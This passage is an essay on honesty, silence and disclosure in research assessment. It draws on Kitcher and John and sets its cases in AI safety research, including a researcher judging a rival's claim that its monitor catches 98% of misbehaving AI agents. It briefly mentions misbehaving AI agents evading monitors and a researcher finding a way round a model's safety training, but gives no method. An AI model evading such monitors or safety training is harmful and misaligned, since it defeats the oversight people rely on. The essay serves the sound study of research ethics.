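In one version of Kitcher's model, *n* researchers using a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly adding researchers raises the chance towards *p*. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between method A, with *p* = 60%, and method B, with *p* = 30%, and *k* is 0.05 for both. Kitcher assumed that the two methods would never both succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

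A researcher who mainly wants the prize for solving the problem cares about a method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. So she will leave a crowded method for a less promising one that fewer people use.

| How researchers choose | Using A | Using B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner divides them as well as possible | 57 | 43 | 83% |
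| Each pursues the prize and knows the true odds | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| Each pursues the prize, but false assessments put B's *p* at 10% | 100 | 0 | 60% |

In Kitcher's model, selfish researchers divide their work almost as well as a planner would. Kitcher thought personal and national loyalties could have similar benefits, and suggested that even fraud might sometimes be useful. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to rule it out, and Kitcher thought geology was better off for his persistence.

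The last row, which extends Kitcher's example, shows why his argument does not excuse dishonest assessment. Prize-seekers spread out only because they know roughly how good each method is. Kitcher recognised this assumption and defended it as an idealised version of scientists' ordinary sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Much of that sense comes from reading and hearing assessments. When assessors understate how good method B is, everyone chooses method A and the benefit of spreading out is lost.

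A lie in the other direction could help. If false praise convinced everyone that B was as promising as A, they would split evenly between the two, and the field's chance of success would rise from 81% to 83%. But an assessor would have to know the true odds and predict how everyone else would respond, and the lie could backfire if others were already exaggerating. She can encourage variety more safely by saying that a method is unlikely to work and that more people should try it anyway.

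### Can honesty damage trust in science?

John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor explains his reasons. A scientist speaking for a panel may properly report its conclusion even if she disagrees. Openness can backfire because the public has a mistaken picture of how science works. When scientists admit uncertainty, people may mistake this for incompetence and governments may delay action. John accepts honesty as the default, but thinks institutions should sometimes simplify or give false precision to lead people to well-supported beliefs, which he calls "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading.

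John's main example is climate science. In 2009 someone published private emails in which climate researchers talked of hiding a decline and keeping papers out of a report. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, says that closer inspection found nothing like fraud, but the emails looked bad to people who didn't know how scientists talk among themselves. *Lying increases trust in science* supports part of John's argument, finding that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. It recommends teaching the public that science is fallible, rather than lying.

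Moore objects that well-leading works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and doesn't know about it, and that it does more damage if they find out. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who said his colleagues hide their doubts about free trade in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". An AI safety researcher might similarly avoid criticising a weak paper on deceptive models because people who dismiss the risk would quote her. Figdor adds that the public can choose between many competing sources, and that science journalists, whose main job is communication, do hold themselves to honesty and openness. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

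Even if John is right about institutions that report an established consensus, his argument gives little support to someone judging a new paper, because no consensus exists yet to lead people towards. Moore points out that most people rely on intermediaries who have looked more closely than they have, such as a parliamentary inquiry or a trusted newspaper. Research assessors do much the same job. If they also hide faults for the public's good, nobody is left to discover that the experts are wrong.

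John's argument about panels applies to assessors. An evaluator can announce her team's verdict while privately disagreeing, provided she makes clear that it is the team's. His standard also rules out much of the softening that assessors might want to do, because it forbids what he calls wishful speaking. People speak wishfully when they make a claim that falls short of scientific standards because they want the benefits of others believing it, whether or not it is true. A reviewer does this if he calls a friend's weak paper sound to help the friend's career.

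### Reasons for holding back

A rule from Christiano helps to separate good reasons for softening or withholding a judgement from bad ones. *Taking integrity literally* quotes him as weighing the consequences of each option as if choosing it would tell everyone that he is the kind of person who chooses it. An assessor would still be useful if everyone knew that she keeps promises of confidentiality, but her praise would be worthless if everyone knew that she inflates her friends' scores.

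The table applies this test to six common reasons. Recusal means openly stepping aside from a judgement because of an interest in it.

| Reason | Does it justify silence? | Does it justify milder wording? | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of confidentiality | Yes, about the protected facts | No | That a promise limits what she can say, unless that is itself secret |
| Information that could help someone do harm | Yes, about the dangerous details | No | That she has left out details, and why |
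| Kindness to a junior author | In public, if nobody is relying on the work | In tone, but not in the verdict | Any personal or supervisory tie |
| Lack of expertise | Yes, about what she cannot judge | Only as far as she is really unsure | Which parts she checked |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Only through recusal | No | The relationship |
| Hope of influence from inside | For a limited time, if her silence reassures nobody | No | Her employer, and that she cannot speak freely |

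A promise to keep facts confidential doesn't justify softening an opinion about public work, but it may require a researcher to withhold that opinion. Suppose a laboratory shows her confidential tests in which its monitoring system failed, and a journalist then asks about the laboratory's published paper on the system, which looks sound. Praising the paper would mislead him, so she should decline to comment on the system at all. If the failure could endanger people, whistleblower law may protect her if she reports it to the authorities. She should also avoid promises that cover opinions as well as facts, as OpenAI's old non-disparagement clause did.

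When some details are dangerous, a researcher should withhold only those details. If she finds a way round a model's safety training, she can report that the defence fails, and how often, while giving the method only to the developer. Calling the failure minor would not make anyone safer. Since readers cannot check a method they haven't seen, she should ask another qualified person to confirm that it works.

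A researcher can be kind to a junior author by choosing the right time and place, giving credit for what works and leaving out sarcasm. She should still tell him about a fatal flaw, because otherwise he may spend another year on a method that cannot work. She doesn't have to criticise an obscure workshop paper in public, but once a company cites it as evidence that a model is safe, people who rely on the model need to know about the flaw.

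An assessor who lacks expertise should say so, because her doubt is part of an accurate judgement. She might report that she checked a paper's statistics but not its chemistry. She should not pretend to be ignorant to avoid a quarrel.

Loyalty, as Kitcher suggested, can be a good reason for a researcher to join a colleague's project or openly advocate for it. It is not a reason to tell a funder that the project is stronger than she thinks it is.

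The hope of keeping influence is a reason for silence that is harder to dismiss. A laboratory researcher may reasonably think that a private warning to the head of security will do more good than a public post that gets her fired. But she can always tell herself that she will use her influence later, and each compromise makes the next easier to justify. She could write down what she expects to change and by when, and show the note to someone she trusts. If nothing has changed by that date, she no longer has this reason to stay quiet.

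### When silence sounds like approval

In *Scientific deceit*, John argues that a scientist's silence deceives when people expect her to speak up if something is wrong, and therefore take her silence to mean that a claim is well established. A senior epidemiologist who deliberately stays out of a debate about a vaccine may know that the public will take her silence as a sign that it is safe. An unknown scientist who fails to publish a minor negative result misleads nobody. By this standard, well-known safety researchers and anyone whose job is to raise concerns have less freedom to stay silent than newcomers.

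John also describes how someone can mislead by choosing which true statements to make. In his example, an epidemiologist says on the radio on successive days that one study of a vaccine found no side effects, that another found none, and that nobody knows how the vaccine could cause them. She never mentions the animal studies that did find side effects. An AI researcher who comments only on her friends' good papers misleads people in the same way.

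Selective refusals can also reveal what she is trying to hide. Suppose her friends have written 100 papers, half of them weak. She declines to comment on any of the 50 weak ones and, for lack of time, on 5 of the others. Anyone who knows her habit can work out that a paper she won't discuss has a 91% chance of being weak (50 out of 55).

A researcher can withhold a judgement without hinting at it if she decides which papers she won't comment on before she reads them. If she never comments on friends' work, and says so, her refusal to discuss a friend's paper reveals nothing about its quality. The same rule works for companies whose confidential information she has.

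### A question about a rival's paper

Suppose a safety researcher at a laboratory is speaking at a conference, and a journalist asks her about a rival company's new paper, in which the company claims that its monitoring system catches 98% of misbehaving AI agents. She has read the paper and seen a serious flaw. The company tested the system only on misbehaviour that its own staff had scripted, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch anything they did not think of. Her employer's unpublished tests have the same flaw.

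| Response | What she says | What the audience may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full candour | The 98% figure is unreliable, and so are her employer's own results | Little, if she describes both accurately |
| Partial candour with disclosure | The figure is unreliable; she works for a competitor and cannot discuss its internal tests, so nobody should assume they are better | That her employer has solved the problem, if they miss the warning |
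| Recusal | She works for a competitor, so someone independent should judge the paper | Little, if she always declines such questions |
| Silence | She changes the subject, or says it is good to see companies publish | That an expert found nothing wrong |

Full candour would tell the audience the most, and it would be the right choice if the researcher's employer had published its tests. But the tests are confidential, and the flaw may not be dangerous enough for the law to protect her if she reveals them. She could lose her job for disclosing results she might have persuaded her employer to publish.

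Partial candour is therefore the best answer. The audience learns what is wrong with the paper and can discount her opinion because of where she works. Her warning about her employer matters as much as the criticism, because without it people would probably infer that her own company does better, even if everything she said was true. She should use the same words whenever she discusses a competitor, so that they don't signal when she is keeping a secret. She can also suggest asking every laboratory, including hers, whether it tested its system on misbehaviour that its staff had not scripted.

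When an Anthropic researcher criticised xAI in July 2025, he admitted that his own company's release practices had problems too. He could do so because those problems were already public.

She could reasonably recuse herself if an independent expert were sitting beside her, but recusal would be a poor choice if few people understood the method and customers were about to rely on it. If she had reviewed the paper for a conference, she would also have to keep to the published version and leave out anything she had learned in confidence.

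Changing the subject is the worst response, because the journalist has asked someone expected to know. Polite praise for publishing would shade the judgement.

She has just told the public that this kind of test is unreliable, so after the conference she should tell her managers in writing that the company's tests have the same fault and ask them to fix it or make it public. If the company later uses those tests to advertise its system, she can no longer defend her silence as harmless.

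### Should critics show a draft first?

A researcher who writes up her criticism of a rival's work must decide whether to show the rival a draft first. Supporters of giving notice say it catches mistakes and lets readers see the reply alongside the criticism. It is also fairer to the people criticised, since a false accusation can spread before they can answer it.

Opponents reply that published work is open to public criticism, and that extra steps discourage critics who already gain little from speaking. A powerful organisation could use the time to pressure the critic or her employer. It could ask for a gentler tone as well as factual corrections. METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after hearing from OpenAI. A junior critic who needs to stay anonymous may be unable to send a draft safely.

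The disagreement is partly about how many errors advance notice corrects and how many critics it discourages. Suppose critics would publish 100 critiques without giving notice, 20 of them seriously wrong. If notice corrects three-quarters of the errors but discourages a quarter of the critics, regardless of the quality of their work, readers get about 71 sound critiques and 4 wrong ones, instead of 80 and 20. That looks like a good trade. If it discourages half the critics, readers get about 48 sound critiques and 3 wrong ones, and many flawed papers go unchallenged.

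Both rates probably depend on the kind of criticism. A critic who alleges private misconduct can easily get facts wrong, so she should normally ask for a response. A critic who points out a missing comparison in a published paper can work from the paper alone, so advance notice is a courtesy. If she has found a security flaw, she should tell the developer first, so it can fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. Someone who fears retaliation can ask a trusted intermediary to check the facts without revealing her name.

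In this case the researcher is criticising a published method, so she doesn't have to give the rival notice. If she does, she could allow a week, ask for factual corrections in writing, and publish on the agreed date whether or not the rival replies. She should also say what she changed. If the rival points out that she missed an appendix where it tested some unscripted misbehaviour, she should correct the error and soften her conclusion, because she now has more reason to think well of the paper.
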